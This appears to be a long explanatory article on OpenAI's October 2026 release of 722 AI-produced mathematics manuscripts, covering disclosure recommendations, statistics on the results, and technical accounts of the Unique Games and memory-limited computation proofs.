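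The company should also document how it came to use AI on each problem. For Navier–Stokes, the reason was a rumour about competitors. When a company releases many results at once, the group wants a separate document that covers all of them, explains how the company chose the problems, and gives the number of other problems "of comparable difficulty" that its models failed to solve.

The September claim most obviously lacked this last number. One hundred solutions from 200 attempts would mean that the model could probably solve many more problems of the same kind, while 100 from 10,000 would mean that it usually fails. The restriction to comparable difficulty is sensible, because including a few thousand hopeless problems would make any model look weak, and including a few thousand easy ones would make it look strong. But the restriction is hard to apply, because mathematicians often cannot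 tell how difficult an open problem is until somebody solves it, and the company itself would decide which failures count as comparable.

The group wants companies to formalize proofs in Lean as far as possible. Each set of Lean files should include a challenge file for Comparator and, ideally, data linking passages of the paper to the corresponding Lean code. If formalization would delay a release too long, the company should say how much it has formalized. It might have formalized a proof except for standard results that mathematicians already accept. Such a proof offers less assurance than a Lean certificate, because a person still has to check that the standard results are established and applied correctly.

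These requests are in tension with the group's first principle, that companies should release significant results as soon as possible. OpenAI had already held back more than 100 results by then, and fully formalizing each one could have delayed their release much longer. As a compromise, the group accepted incomplete formalization as long as the company is open about it.

Other recommendations respond to complaints about earlier releases. The group says companies should search the literature for ideas related to those in their proofs and cite the papers that introduced them, even if the model found them independently. Companies should also have a model rewrite each proof as a conventional paper, with a friendly introduction and precise theorems, instead of leaving that work to mathematicians. The group wants these papers deposited in scholarly repositories that no AI company controls, where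 every paper has a permanent identifier and readers can see later changes. It strongly recommends that companies stop using mathematical results to market their models.

Even a well-written and formalized proof needs people to study it. The group says companies are responsible for funding that work in proportion to the importance and complexity of what they release. It wants existing nonprofit institutions with established procedures to choose who receives the money, rather than the companies or the group itself. A company that chose the recipients could steer research towards results that make its own model look good. OpenAI said it had drawn on the recommendations when it published the results a week later.

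### The request to stop

AGMAI began the document with a more fundamental demand. It does not endorse testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other scientists cannot use, and it asked companies "to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models". The detailed recommendations are for companies that continue to do so.

Without access to the model, mathematicians can check a published proof, but they cannot repeat the attempts, try similar problems or measure how often the model fails. They depend on OpenAI's account for this information, however complete the prompts and cost estimates are. Access would also let them choose the questions.

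However, if OpenAI had followed the request from the start, the internal model would not have attempted these problems before its release, and some of the answers would have come later or from someone else. The group evidently considered this acceptable, but OpenAI did not. OpenAI wrote in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which accompanied the October release, that it was working to release the model responsibly and that continuing to test its internal models on mathematics would help it develop better tools for scientists.

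## The release of 6 October: how many problems, from which fields and how old

On 6 October, a week after the advisory group published its recommendations, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on GitHub. Outsiders could now see which problems the internal model had worked on besides the equations of fluid flow. The overview, which includes titles and abstracts, is about 40 pages long. According to *OpenAI倒了一座“屎山”，数学家正捏着鼻子在里面淘金* (2026), an article from the Chinese science outlet 果壳, one mathematician took most of an hour to read the overview. Four days after the release, nobody had read all the manuscripts, not even OpenAI's researchers.

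### From 722 manuscripts to 372 results

OpenAI sorted the manuscripts into 372 groups, each of which counts as one result. A group can contain a main result, supporting arguments, corollaries (theorems that follow with little extra work) and alternative proofs, according to 观点新媒体's *OpenAI发布大量数学成果 Github上线722份手稿* (2026). There are just under two manuscripts per result on average, but the average varies by field. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index on the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's website, lists 73 manuscripts for 40 results in theoretical computer science and 50 for 37 in combinatorics.

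The number of results only roughly matches the number of problems. Result 87, for example, proves both versions of a conjecture about the volumes of convex bodies. A single theorem about elliptic curves, however, requires both Result 2 and Result 6, according to *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题* (2026), a guide to the release by the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心.

Some results also depend on others. Leech and colleagues point out that the manuscript on Hilbert's tenth problem uses two others from the same release, and that four manuscripts cite the one on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. An error in one manuscript could therefore undermine several results.

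*OpenAI一次性公开377项AI数学成果* (杨, 2026), a short news item of 8 October, gives a different total, 377. It cites foreign media and doesn't explain the difference. The difference may come from OpenAI's numbering, which skips at least one number. The computer science results run from 102 to 142, but there is no 123. Anyone who took the last number in the catalogue as the total would therefore count too many. OpenAI may also have added results after the release.

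### Seventeen fields

The release covers 17 fields. 机器之心 gives the number of results for four of them, including the three largest.

| Field | Results | Share of the 372 | A problem from this field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical computer science | 40 | 11% | How quickly can a computer find the best schedule for three identical machines? |
| Combinatorics | 37 | 10% | How many colours does the plane need if points one unit apart must differ? |
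| Algebraic and complex geometry | 36 | 10% | Kuznetsov's conjecture on which cubic fourfolds have a simple parametrisation |
| Number theory | 31 | 8% | Is Catalan's constant, 1 − 1/9 + 1/25 − 1/49 + …, irrational? |
| The 13 other fields | 228 | 61% | Kaplansky's zero-divisor conjecture on group algebras |

No field dominates the release. The other 13 fields, which include mathematical physics, differential geometry and operator algebras, have an average of between 17 and 18 results each. This spread supports OpenAI's statement of 21 September that the model had solved problems "across most areas of mathematics". It also means that no mathematician could judge more than a small part of the release alone.

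### Full solutions, special cases and counterexamples

By Leech and colleagues' count, OpenAI claims to have solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems in full (about 235) and special cases of another 27 per cent (about 100), leaving about 37 others. About 42 per cent of the results came with a complete Lean certificate.

The best-known problems are mostly among the partial results. None of the manuscripts fully solves any of the five Millennium Prize Problems still open in October, as 王 (2026) noted in *OpenAI一次性发布700篇数学论文* when summarizing a Nature report, but the release includes results related to three of them. The result on the Hodge conjecture concerns only CM abelian varieties, a class of shapes with unusually many symmetries. The result on the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture concerns almost all members of certain infinite families of elliptic curves. For the Riemann hypothesis,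 the model proved every case of a weaker statement about the same function, the Riemann zeta function.

The remaining tenth probably consists largely of improved bounds. One title in the computer science section, for instance, is "Matrix multiplication with exponent at most 9/4". The exponent measures how fast the number of arithmetic operations grows with the size of the matrices. Nobody has ruled out an exponent of 2, so a bound of 9/4 would be progress but would not settle the exact value.

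Whether a result counts as a full solution can depend on the problem's wording. Before October, mathematicians knew that colouring the plane so that points one unit apart always have different colours takes five, six or seven colours. The model proved that five are not enough. This fully answers the question "Are five colours enough?", but "How many colours are needed?" still has two possible answers, six and seven. The figure of 63 per cent therefore depends partly on how OpenAI worded the problems.

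Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples, or 21 per cent of the results. 机器之心 found only about 50 results whose abstracts mention a disproof or a counterexample, but it describes this as a rough search, and a word search misses abstracts that use different wording. The results that 机器之心 selected are mostly disproofs in algebra and operator algebras, and mostly proofs in most other fields.

About a fifth of the internal model's results are counterexamples, a much smaller share than would be likely if it had mainly searched for exceptions. One might expect AI to be especially good at finding counterexamples, because a computer can try many candidates and only one has to work. The Jacobian conjecture was disproved by a counterexample in July.

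Some counterexamples require a proof, rather than a few minutes' check of a single object. The model disproved Hadwiger's conjecture, a generalisation of the four-colour theorem for maps, with arbitrarily large networks, and it had to prove that all of them violate the conjecture.

### How old the problems were

In September, OpenAI had called the problems "long-standing". This is true of the famous ones, but the specific question the model worked on was often posed later than the date usually given for the well-known problem.

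| Year | Problem | Does the release answer the original question? |
|---|---|---|
| 1859 | Riemann hypothesis | No, it proves a weaker statement |
| 1900 | Hilbert's tenth problem | No, it concerns fractions instead of whole numbers |
| 1908 | Koebe's conjecture on circle domains | Yes |
| 1917 | Kakeya's needle problem | No, it concerns later versions in three and four dimensions |
| 1939 | Mahler's conjecture on convex bodies | Yes |
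| 1943 | Hadwiger's conjecture on networks | Yes, the conjecture is false |
| 1950 | Colours needed for the plane | Partly, six or seven remain |
| 1979 | Goldfeld's conjecture on elliptic curves | Yes, but without a Lean certificate at the time of the release |
| 2002 | Unique Games Conjecture | Yes |

The oldest date goes back to Bernhard Riemann. The Riemann hypothesis itself stayed open until 20 November, when Levent Alpöge proved it with internal Claude models, according to djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Yuri Matiyasevich settled Hilbert's original question of 1900 in 1970, when he completed a proof that no general method can decide whether an equation has a solution in whole numbers, but the version for fractions remained open.

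Paul Koebe's problem, at 118 years old, is therefore the oldest in the table that the model solved as originally posed. Koebe conjectured that every region of the plane can be reshaped, without changing any angles, into one whose boundary consists only of circles and points. The model proved this conjecture.

The plane-colouring problem is 76 years old, which is fairly typical of the famous problems in the release. The median year in the table is 1939. These figures would overstate the age of all 372 problems, because 机器之心 deliberately picked the most famous and the oldest. Most of the others are less well known, and many are probably younger.

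Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture, at 24 years old, is the youngest problem in the table. Some questions became approachable only recently. One manuscript concerns a "quantum" version of the geometric Langlands conjecture, whose ordinary version Dennis Gaitsgory and colleagues proved in 2024 in papers totaling nearly a thousand pages. The lack of an earlier solution is weak evidence that the quantum version is difficult, since mathematicians had had the necessary tools for only two years.

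### How many were important

Leech and colleagues report that the release includes apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI models in ProofAtlas' *Top 500 open problems in mathematics* (2026). ProofAtlas is a website where AI agents do mathematical research, including looking for proofs.

The ranking starts from 1,273 problems. Language models compare two problems at a time and judge which is more important. They consider what a solution would mean, how central the problem is to its field, whether it affects other fields, how famous it is and whether it has practical uses. A statistical model then combines the judgements into one ranking, much as chess ratings follow from the results of individual games. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models each have a weight of 1, and the Chinese models GLM and DeepSeek have weights of 0.95 and 0.9.

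ProofAtlas estimates the uncertainty by resampling the comparisons 1,000 times and recalculating the ranking each time. This shows how much a problem's rank depends on the particular comparisons the models made. Resampling can't reveal a bias that all the models share, such as a bias toward problems with famous names, which appear often in their training data. ProofAtlas describes the ranking as a model-based assessment, not a consensus of experts.

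With that reservation, 90 out of 500 problems, or 18 per cent of the list, is a high number. It would be about a quarter of the release if each of the 90 matched one result. But the figure may include problems solved only in special cases. The ProofAtlas edition of 6 October labels 243 of the 500 problems as open with some special cases already solved, so the count could change considerably depending on how strictly one defines "solved".

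Number theory accounts for only 8 per cent of OpenAI's results, while number theory and arithmetic geometry account for 117 of ProofAtlas's 500 problems, or 23 per cent. Part of this gap comes from ProofAtlas's broader category. The rest could mean that OpenAI gave the model fewer number theory problems, or that the model solved fewer of them. Theoretical computer science accounts for about 11 per cent of both OpenAI's results and ProofAtlas's problems.

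### Where the problems came from and how OpenAI chose them

OpenAI turned to open problems because its models were close to full marks on the existing mathematics tests, according to AppSo's *OpenAI甩出722篇数学论文，奥特曼要让数字家“瘫坐”？* (2026). 王 reports that a company spokesperson told Nature that OpenAI evaluates and improves its models on hard frontier problems in every science. The purpose was therefore to test the model, which helps to explain the breadth of the collection, since thousands of questions from many fields are useful for a test whether or not anybody needs the answers soon.

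OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. It did not name their sources in its announcement, but the results show that many came from well-known collections and from individual mathematicians' conjectures. The problems include a question from the list that David Hilbert presented in 1900 and several conjectures that Irving Kaplansky posed in the middle of the twentieth century. They also include Erdős's conjecture that every set of positive whole numbers whose reciprocals add up to infinity contains arbitrarily long evenly spaced sequences. The model proved this conjecture, for which Erdős had offered $5,000.

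AppSo reports that OpenAI grouped the model's answers and selected them by importance. So the company chose both which problems to pose and which answers to publish. The shares of full solutions, special cases and counterexamples describe only the published answers, and they could be different for everything the model produced. If OpenAI considered special cases less important and dropped more of them than full solutions, for example, the 63 per cent would overstate how often the model's answers were complete.

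OpenAI partly met the advisory group's request for an account of failures by publishing the number of problems it had tried. About 3,600 of the 4,000 have no published result. Readers cannot tell from these figures how many of those were about as hard as the problems the model solved and how many were far harder.

### One agent and one prompt

*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reported that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, whereas the Navier–Stokes proof used about 10,000 agents.

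OpenAI said that an average result took roughly as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service, but did not give a cost in dollars. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that this is 1 to 20 million tokens and would cost $100 to $1,000. August's ten results, at roughly $200 each, fall within that range. At $1,000 each, the 372 results would have cost about $370,000 in total, a small fraction of the several million dollars that OpenAI spent on Navier–Stokes.

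These figures cover only the attempts that led to a published result. The model made nearly eleven attempts for each published result. If a failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, all 4,000 would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or between about $1,100 and $11,000 per published result. The total could be higher, because a model that finds no proof may keep running until it reaches a limit.

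At least two of the most famous results did not come from the standard procedure. OpenAI singles out the quasi-Riemann hypothesis in its repository notes, according to Leech and colleagues, and the Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties, according to 机器之心. Leech and colleagues infer that the former needed far more computing than the average of three hours' worth. If OpenAI included it in that average, it could have used at most the total for all 372 results, which is about 1,100 hours, or $370,000 at Leech and colleagues' prices. The average is therefore a guide to the ordinary results in the release but not to its most famous theorems.

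Outsiders can't easily check how much help the model received. Leech and colleagues found that only ten of the 372 results came with the prompts and short summaries of how the model had reached the proof. The other 362 are open to a general concern that Adamczewski and Bloom had already raised, that human insight may steer a search to an unknown degree when companies don't publish their prompts.

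### The success rate

The 372 published results amount to 9.3 per cent of the 4,000 problems OpenAI posed. This release was the first in which OpenAI gave both the number of results and the number of attempts for a large batch. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Terence Tao's complaint about earlier AI mathematics: "Successes are announced and failures are not."

The 9.3 per cent rate is approximate. It falls to 5.9 per cent if one counts only the 235 or so full solutions. OpenAI's selection by importance may have removed some correct answers, in which case the model solved more problems than the release contains. A single result can also contain the answers to two of the 4,000 problems. Finally, 4,000 is a round number, and if the real number of problems was between 3,500 and 4,500, the rate would lie between 8.3 and 10.6 per cent.

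The figure is also not comparable with September's 45 per cent, which probably refers to a different collection of problems. Suppose the 4,000 problems included 400 on which the model had a 45 per cent success rate, giving 180 results. The other 192 results would then have come from the remaining 3,600 problems, a rate of 5.3 per cent. Both published figures could therefore be correct without any change in the model's ability.

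The standard for success could also have differed. A company testing its model may accept an answer that looks right to a person or another model, whether or not it is important enough to publish.

### Which results were already there on 21 September

The October release probably includes most of the more than 100 results that OpenAI claimed on 21 September, because the advisory group's first task was to advise on how to publish them. If OpenAI counted only full solutions in September and published all of them in October, they make up more than two fifths of the roughly 235 full solutions. The share could be lower if OpenAI also counted special cases in September, or if it left out some of September's results as unimportant.

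The dates on the manuscripts are not enough to identify these results. The manuscript on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis is dated 30 September and the one on Hilbert's tenth problem 6 October, both after the announcement. But each date is for a version of the text, and the model may have found the proof earlier. OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes result three days after the agents had reached the proof, and a large batch of manuscripts could easily take longer to write up.

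OpenAI posted the manuscripts at 6 p.m. Eastern time on 6 October, according to the Scientific American report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). But one of the two manuscripts that the proof of Hilbert's tenth problem relies on, about elliptic curves, is dated 7 October. Either the date follows another time zone or OpenAI replaced the file with a revised version, and in both cases it is not the date of the discovery. A manuscript dated before 21 September would be a strong candidate for the earlier batch, but a result with a later date could still belong to it.

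## Unique Games and memory-limited computation: two complexity proofs dated 23 September

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture was very probably among the results that OpenAI had on 21 September, although the manuscript is dated 23 September. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), a friend texted Dor Minzer, an expert on the conjecture at MIT, on the morning of 11 September to ask whether he was close to settling it. More messages followed, with rumours that OpenAI had already settled it. If the rumours were right, the internal model found the proof within two weeks of the start of its training. A second manuscript with the same date proves that L = RL = BPL, a theorem about computers with very little memory. Both results belong to computational complexity, the study of how much time, memory or randomness a problem requires.

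### Hard problems and approximate answers

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one takes much longer. For example, it is easy to check whether a colouring of a map gives neighbouring countries different colours, but it can be hard to find such a colouring with only three colours. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, in which case no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm. For NP-hard optimization problems, one option is to accept an approximate answer. If the best possible solution scores 100, an algorithm with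 an approximation ratio of 0.9 always finds one that scores at least 90. For some problems, achieving better than a certain ratio is also NP-hard.

### What Khot conjectured

A unique game consists of variables, a fixed set of labels and a list of constraints. Each constraint links two variables through a permutation, which matches every label of one variable with exactly one label of the other. The task is to give each variable a label so that as many constraints as possible hold.

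Suppose there are three variables, x, y and z, and three labels, 0, 1 and 2, which one adds modulo 3, so that 2 + 1 = 0. The constraints are

y = x + 1, z = y + 1 and z = x + 1.

The first two constraints imply z = x + 2, which contradicts the third. The labels x = 0, y = 1 and z = 2 satisfy the first two, so the best possible score is 2/3.

If the third constraint were z = x + 2, all three could hold, and an algorithm could easily discover this. It would try a label for x, work out labels for y and z from the constraints, and try another label for x if it met a contradiction. This method fails if even 1 per cent of the constraints in a large game are wrong, because one wrong constraint spoils every label derived from it.

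In 2002 Subhash Khot, then a doctoral student, made this difficulty precise. He conjectured that for every ε > 0 there is a number r such that, for unique games with at most r labels, it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which some labelling satisfies at least a fraction 1 − ε of the constraints from games in which no labelling satisfies more than a fraction ε. When ε = 0.01, these fractions are 99 per cent and 1 per cent. Random labels satisfy a fraction 1/r of the constraints on average, so r must be at least 100 in this case.

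OpenAI's theorem confirms the conjecture in full. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026), an AI-assisted survey of 38 results from the October release, gives the exact statement. For any ε and δ between 0 and 1/2, chosen independently, a polynomial-time procedure converts any instance of 3SAT, a standard NP-hard problem about logical formulas, into a unique game. If some choice of true and false values satisfies the formula, then some labelling of the game satisfies at least a fraction 1 − ε of the constraints. Otherwise, no labelling satisfies more than a fraction δ of them.

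### Max-Cut, Vertex Cover and other constraint problems

The conjecture became famous because of what it implies about other problems. One is Max-Cut, in which the task is to divide a network's points into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. In a triangle, at most two of the three links can run between the groups.

The best efficient algorithm, which Michel Goemans and David Williamson published in 1995, represents each point of the network by an arrow in a high-dimensional space. A semidefinite program, an optimization problem that computers can solve efficiently, turns the arrows of linked points as far apart as possible. The algorithm then cuts the space with a random plane and groups the points by the side on which their arrows lie. If two arrows are 134 degrees apart, the plane separates them with probability 134/180, or about 0.744. The program counts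 their link as (1 − cos 134°)/2, or about 0.847, of a cut link. The ratio of the first number to the second is about 0.878, the lowest for any angle, so the algorithm achieves at least 0.878 of the maximum.

Researchers had proved NP-hardness only for ratios above 16/17, about 0.941 (Fei, Minzer and Wang, 2026, *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness*), so an efficient algorithm with a ratio of 0.9 remained conceivable even if P ≠ NP. In 2007, Khot and three colleagues showed that the Unique Games Conjecture rules out such an algorithm. Their result no longer depends on that conjecture, so no efficient algorithm can guarantee a ratio above 0.878 unless P = NP.

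Vertex Cover asks for the smallest set of points that touches every link of a network. A simple algorithm picks a link that the set does not yet touch, adds both its ends and repeats. Every solution must contain at least one end of each chosen link, so the algorithm's set is at most twice as large as necessary. Before October, the best hardness result ruled out only ratios below √2, about 1.414. Khot and Oded Regev had shown that 2 is the optimal ratio if the Unique Games Conjecture is true, so the simple algorithm is now known to be essentially the best possible.

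The most general consequence concerns constraint satisfaction problems, where the goal is to satisfy as many rules of a fixed type as possible, each involving only a few variables. Max-Cut is an example, with the rule "these two points are in different groups". Prasad Raghavendra proved in 2008 that if the conjecture is true, a basic semidefinite program achieves the best possible ratio for every problem of this kind. An efficient algorithm with a better ratio for any of them would therefore prove that P = NP.

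### The evidence before September 2026

Many experts doubted the conjecture, partly because of an algorithm that Sanjeev Arora, Boaz Barak and David Steurer published in 2010. It solves unique games with n variables in roughly exp(n^c) time, where c falls towards zero as ε does. The best known algorithms for 3SAT take far longer, even after an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in late October.

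The algorithm restricted how the conjecture could be proved, but did not disprove it. Suppose c is 0.1 for some ε. If a procedure turned a formula of size n into a unique game of size n⁵, the algorithm would solve the game in time exp(n^0.5), which is implausibly fast for 3SAT. The game's size would have to be at least about n¹⁰. As ε shrinks, the game has to grow by ever higher powers of n, and a successful proof must explain where this growth comes from. Xie points out that OpenAI's procedure is compatible with the algorithm because it produces this growth. Its exponent grows like a tower of powers, 2^(2^(2^…)), as the permitted error shrinks. The game's size is still polynomial in n for each fixed ε, which is all that the conjecture requires.

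The strongest evidence for the Unique Games Conjecture was the 2-to-2 theorem, which several groups completed in 2018. In a 2-to-2 game, each constraint divides each variable's labels into pairs and matches every pair for one variable with a pair for the other. If x has a label from one pair, y may have either label from the matching pair. The theorem is Khot's conjecture for these looser constraints.

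It also implies half of the original conjecture. One can split each 2-to-2 constraint into two permutations that divide its allowed combinations equally. A labelling that satisfies the old constraint then satisfies exactly one of the new ones, so a game with a score near 1 becomes a unique game with a score near 1/2, while a score near 0 stays near 0. It was therefore already NP-hard to distinguish unique games that are half satisfiable from those that are almost unsatisfiable. Proving the full conjecture still required raising the 1/2 to almost 1.

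The proof of the 2-to-2 theorem took several papers. *An Exposition of Dinur-Khot-Kindler-Minzer-Safra’s Proof* explains that the first paper reduced the problem to a hypothesis about a test on the Grassmann graph, a network whose points are subspaces of equal dimension. A later paper reduced that hypothesis to a statement about a simpler code, which Khot, Minzer and Muli Safra proved in 2018. Khot's *On the Proof of the 2-to-2 Games Conjecture* (2019) describes the Grassmann graph's expansion as central to the argument. Expansion is roughly how many links leave each group of points. OpenAI's proof uses the same expansion theorem.

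Minzer had meanwhile been working on a related problem with the doctoral students Yumou Fei and Shuo Wang. They had the proof by the summer but were still writing the paper when the rumours reached them. They finished a 95-page version in three days and posted it on 14 September, according to *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网. The paper proves that for 4-to-1 games, in which four labels of one variable match one label of the other, it is NP-hard to distinguish perfectly satisfiable games from almost unsatisfiable ones.

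Unique Games cannot give a theorem of this kind, because perfectly satisfiable unique games are easy to recognise. The difference matters for colouring. Fei and colleagues deduce that even if a network can be coloured with three colours, it is NP-hard to colour it with k colours, for any fixed k. Previously, this was known only up to k = 5. OpenAI's October release contained a stronger theorem, for 2-to-1 games, but the three mathematicians had published theirs three weeks earlier.

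### Why the older codes were not enough

OpenAI's proof, like the 2018 one, starts from a theorem by Johan Håstad about systems of linear equations modulo 2 in which each equation has three variables. Håstad showed that it is NP-hard to distinguish systems in which almost all the equations can hold at once from systems in which barely more than half can.

The next step widens this gap with a game for two players, Alice and Bob, who cannot communicate. A verifier gives Alice a list of equations and asks for the values of all their variables. It asks Bob for most of the same values, but for some of the equations it asks him about only one of the three variables. The players win if Alice's values satisfy her equations and agree with Bob's. If the system is far from solvable, lengthening the list can make their chance of winning arbitrarily small. But Alice gives more values than Bob, so many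 of her possible answers fit the same answer of his, whereas a unique game requires a one-to-one match.

The proof therefore encodes each player's answer as a long table. The table entries become the variables of the unique game, and each constraint compares two entries. Correct tables have to pass almost every comparison, and tables that do not encode consistent answers have to fail almost every one.

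The long code, a standard tool since the 1990s, has an entry for every yes-or-no question about the message it encodes. The usual check is a noise test, which compares the entries for two questions whose answers differ for only a few possible messages. In a correct encoding, the two entries almost always match. Researchers used the long code to derive the optimal Max-Cut ratio from the conjecture, but with two-entry comparisons it works well only if the starting game is already unique, so it is unsuitable for proving the conjecture itself.

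The Hadamard code has entries only for parity questions, such as whether the sum of bits 2, 5 and 7 is odd. This makes it far shorter than the long code. For a 10-bit message, the Hadamard code has 1,024 entries, while the long code has 2^1024. The Hadamard code also suits linear equations, because each equation is a statement about parity.

But a noise test rejects many correct Hadamard tables. Suppose the message contains 100 ones, and the noise has a 1 per cent chance of changing whether each bit is included in the parity question. The parity then changes with probability (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰)/2, so a correct table would fail about 43 per cent of the comparisons, when it should fail almost none.

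### The new code with a noise test

The internal model found a code that combines the two advantages. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin who has worked on the conjecture since about 2009, read the manuscript on the evening of its release. Her husband, Scott Aaronson, published some of her messages the next day in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). She described "a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", built by "some crazy recursive construction", that was neither the long code nor the known shorter code related to it. She suspected that a more natural code might also give a proof.

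Three weeks later she had a simpler description, "Hadamard with a noise test". Aaronson (2026) reported in *More podcasts, conversations, talks* that by then she had studied the proof with Khot, Håstad, Minzer and other colleagues, and with GPT-6 Astra.

According to Xie, the entries of a correct table come from a fixed rule C that turns a long string of bits x into a shorter string C(x). Adding a string k of a certain kind to x changes the output by k, so C(x + k) = C(x) + k. This suits the constraints of the unique game, which all have the form y = x + b.

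The noise is a random string a, which the test adds to x. The proof chooses its distribution so that two things hold:

- C(x + a) differs from C(x) with a probability of at most p*, which can be as small as one likes. Correct tables therefore pass almost every comparison.
- For every sufficiently large family of independent parity questions about the short strings, the noise changes the answer to at least one question with a probability of at least 1/8, however small p* is.

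The rule C cannot be linear. If it were, its output bits would form a large family of parity questions, and the noise would change at least one of them with probability at least 1/8.

The second property concerns incorrect tables. Any table is a weighted sum of parity functions, and the noise largely cancels the contribution of the complicated ones, so a table that still passes the test often enough must get most of its weight from the simple ones. The 2018 expansion theorem then applies unchanged and yields answers for Alice and Bob from the tables. These answers would win their game too often, which is impossible if the equations are far from solvable.

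The difficulty was to find a rule that is nonlinear but hardly reacts to the noise. The model built it from the map

Q(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₂x₃, x₁x₃, x₁x₂)

over a finite number system in which 1 + 1 = 0. In general, Q(a + b) is not Q(a) + Q(b). In the first component, for example, the difference is a₂b₃ + a₃b₂. But if a and b are multiples of the same vector, these two products are equal, and two equal numbers add up to zero in this system. So Q behaves like a linear map along every line through the origin, although it is not linear overall. This is presumably the quadratic that behaves "like a linear" which Moshkovitz singled out as interesting in its own right.

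The construction draws its noise from such lines and then nests copies of the building block in a tree. Each level slightly weakens the test's ability to detect complicated tables. An argument with harmonic numbers, the sums 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, limits the total loss. This was the other ingredient that Moshkovitz thought might be useful elsewhere.

Apart from the new code, most of the proof uses existing theorems. Barak, Pravesh Kothari and Steurer identified the same obstacle in 2018 and proposed tests based on higher-degree polynomials, but could not fit them into the rest of the reduction. The internal model kept the old degree and changed the noise. Xie searched the literature and found no earlier version of this idea.

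The Lean certificate covers the full statement. Its 475 files also contain Lean proofs of the human theorems the argument uses, including Håstad's theorem, the expansion theorem and the PCP theorem of the 1990s, which underlies most hardness results for approximation. The proof does not depend on any other manuscript in the release. Human explanations of the proof are less complete. Moshkovitz's three-hour public lecture on 4 November did not reach the soundness analysis, which deals with incorrect tables.

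### Direct proofs for Max-Cut and all constraint problems

Moshkovitz also noticed that the release contains direct proofs of the optimal hardness results for Max-Cut and for all constraint satisfaction problems, which do not use the Unique Games theorem. The ratio of 0.878 for Max-Cut, for example, follows either from the direct proof or from that theorem together with the 2007 paper. Having two derivations gives some protection against an error in one of them, although they could share parts.

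The direct results may be closer to what OpenAI had asked for. Xie reports that, according to the model's reasoning summary, the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the best-known theorems in the release, came up as a subgoal of a different prompt about the threshold that the basic semidefinite program achieves.

### L, RL and BPL

The second manuscript concerns memory. L is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve using memory proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input. The algorithm can reread the input any number of times but cannot write on it. For an input of about a million bits, log₂ n is about 20, so the algorithm has some fixed multiple of 20 bits of memory. That is enough to store a few counters and positions in the input, but not a record of everything it has read.

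RL and BPL are the corresponding classes for algorithms that may also flip coins and must finish in polynomial time.

- In RL, the algorithm never answers "yes" when the correct answer is "no", and it answers "yes" with a probability of at least 1/2 when that is correct.
- In BPL, the algorithm may err in both directions but gives the correct answer with a probability of at least 2/3.

Every problem in L is also in RL, and every problem in RL is also in BPL (after a few repetitions to reduce the error). The question was whether coin flips let an algorithm solve any problem it could not solve without them.

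Searching a maze shows why they might. One way to find out whether room t can be reached from room s is to record every room visited, which takes about one bit per room. A random walker needs to remember only the current room and the number of steps so far. If t can be reached, a random walk of polynomial length will probably reach it, so this problem is in RL.

A deterministic algorithm can simulate a randomized one by trying every sequence of coin flips and counting how many lead to "yes", but it needs enough memory to store a sequence. A randomized algorithm with logarithmic memory can flip polynomially many coins, so even one sequence would not fit in that amount of memory.

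### From Nisan's generator to Hoza's record

Noam Nisan's 1992 pseudorandom generator replaces most of the coin flips with computed bits. It starts with a short random block and a list of random hash functions, which are simple formulas that scramble a block. The first step appends the block scrambled by the first hash function. The second step scrambles the starting block with the second hash function, repeats the first step on the result, and appends the output. Each later step repeats all the earlier ones in the same way, so the length doubles each time. With 20-bit blocks and hash functions that take 40 bits each to describe, a seed of 820 bits produces about 21 million bits after 20 doublings.

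The trick works because, halfway through, the algorithm can store too little about the first half of the bits to detect that the second half is related to it. A deterministic algorithm can then try every seed instead of every sequence of coin flips. But each of the roughly log n hash functions takes up about log n bits, so storing the seed alone takes on the order of (log n)² bits of memory.

Michael Saks and Shiyu Zhou reduced this to (log n)^(3/2) in 1999. They treated the computation as a matrix A whose entries are the probabilities of moving from one memory state to another in a single step. The entries of Aⁿ are the probabilities after n steps. *BPL ⊆ L-AC1* gives the exact bound for a matrix with w rows as O((log n)^(3/2) + √(log n) · log w). Saks and Zhou used Nisan's generator for only about √(log n) doublings at a time, then reused the same hash functions for the next stretch. Reuse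 would normally be unsafe because the result of the first stretch depends on those functions. They removed almost all of this dependence by shifting each intermediate result by a small random amount and rounding it.

Omer Reingold solved the maze problem completely in 2005. His algorithm converts the maze into one where each room has a fixed number of exits and every reachable room is about log n steps away. Directions for a route that short fit into logarithmic memory, so the algorithm can try all of them. However, the method relies on two-way corridors. A coin-flipping algorithm usually cannot undo its steps, so its states form a maze of one-way corridors, to which Reingold's theorem does not apply.

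There was little further progress on the general bound. William Hoza improved the Saks–Zhou bound slightly in 2021. His survey, *Recent Progress on Derandomizing Space-Bounded Computation*, covers several new generators and techniques from 2017 to 2022.

| Year | Work | Memory needed to replace the coin flips | Value for n = 2²⁰, without constant factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Nisan | (log n)² | 400 |
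| 1999 | Saks and Zhou | (log n)^(3/2) | 89 |
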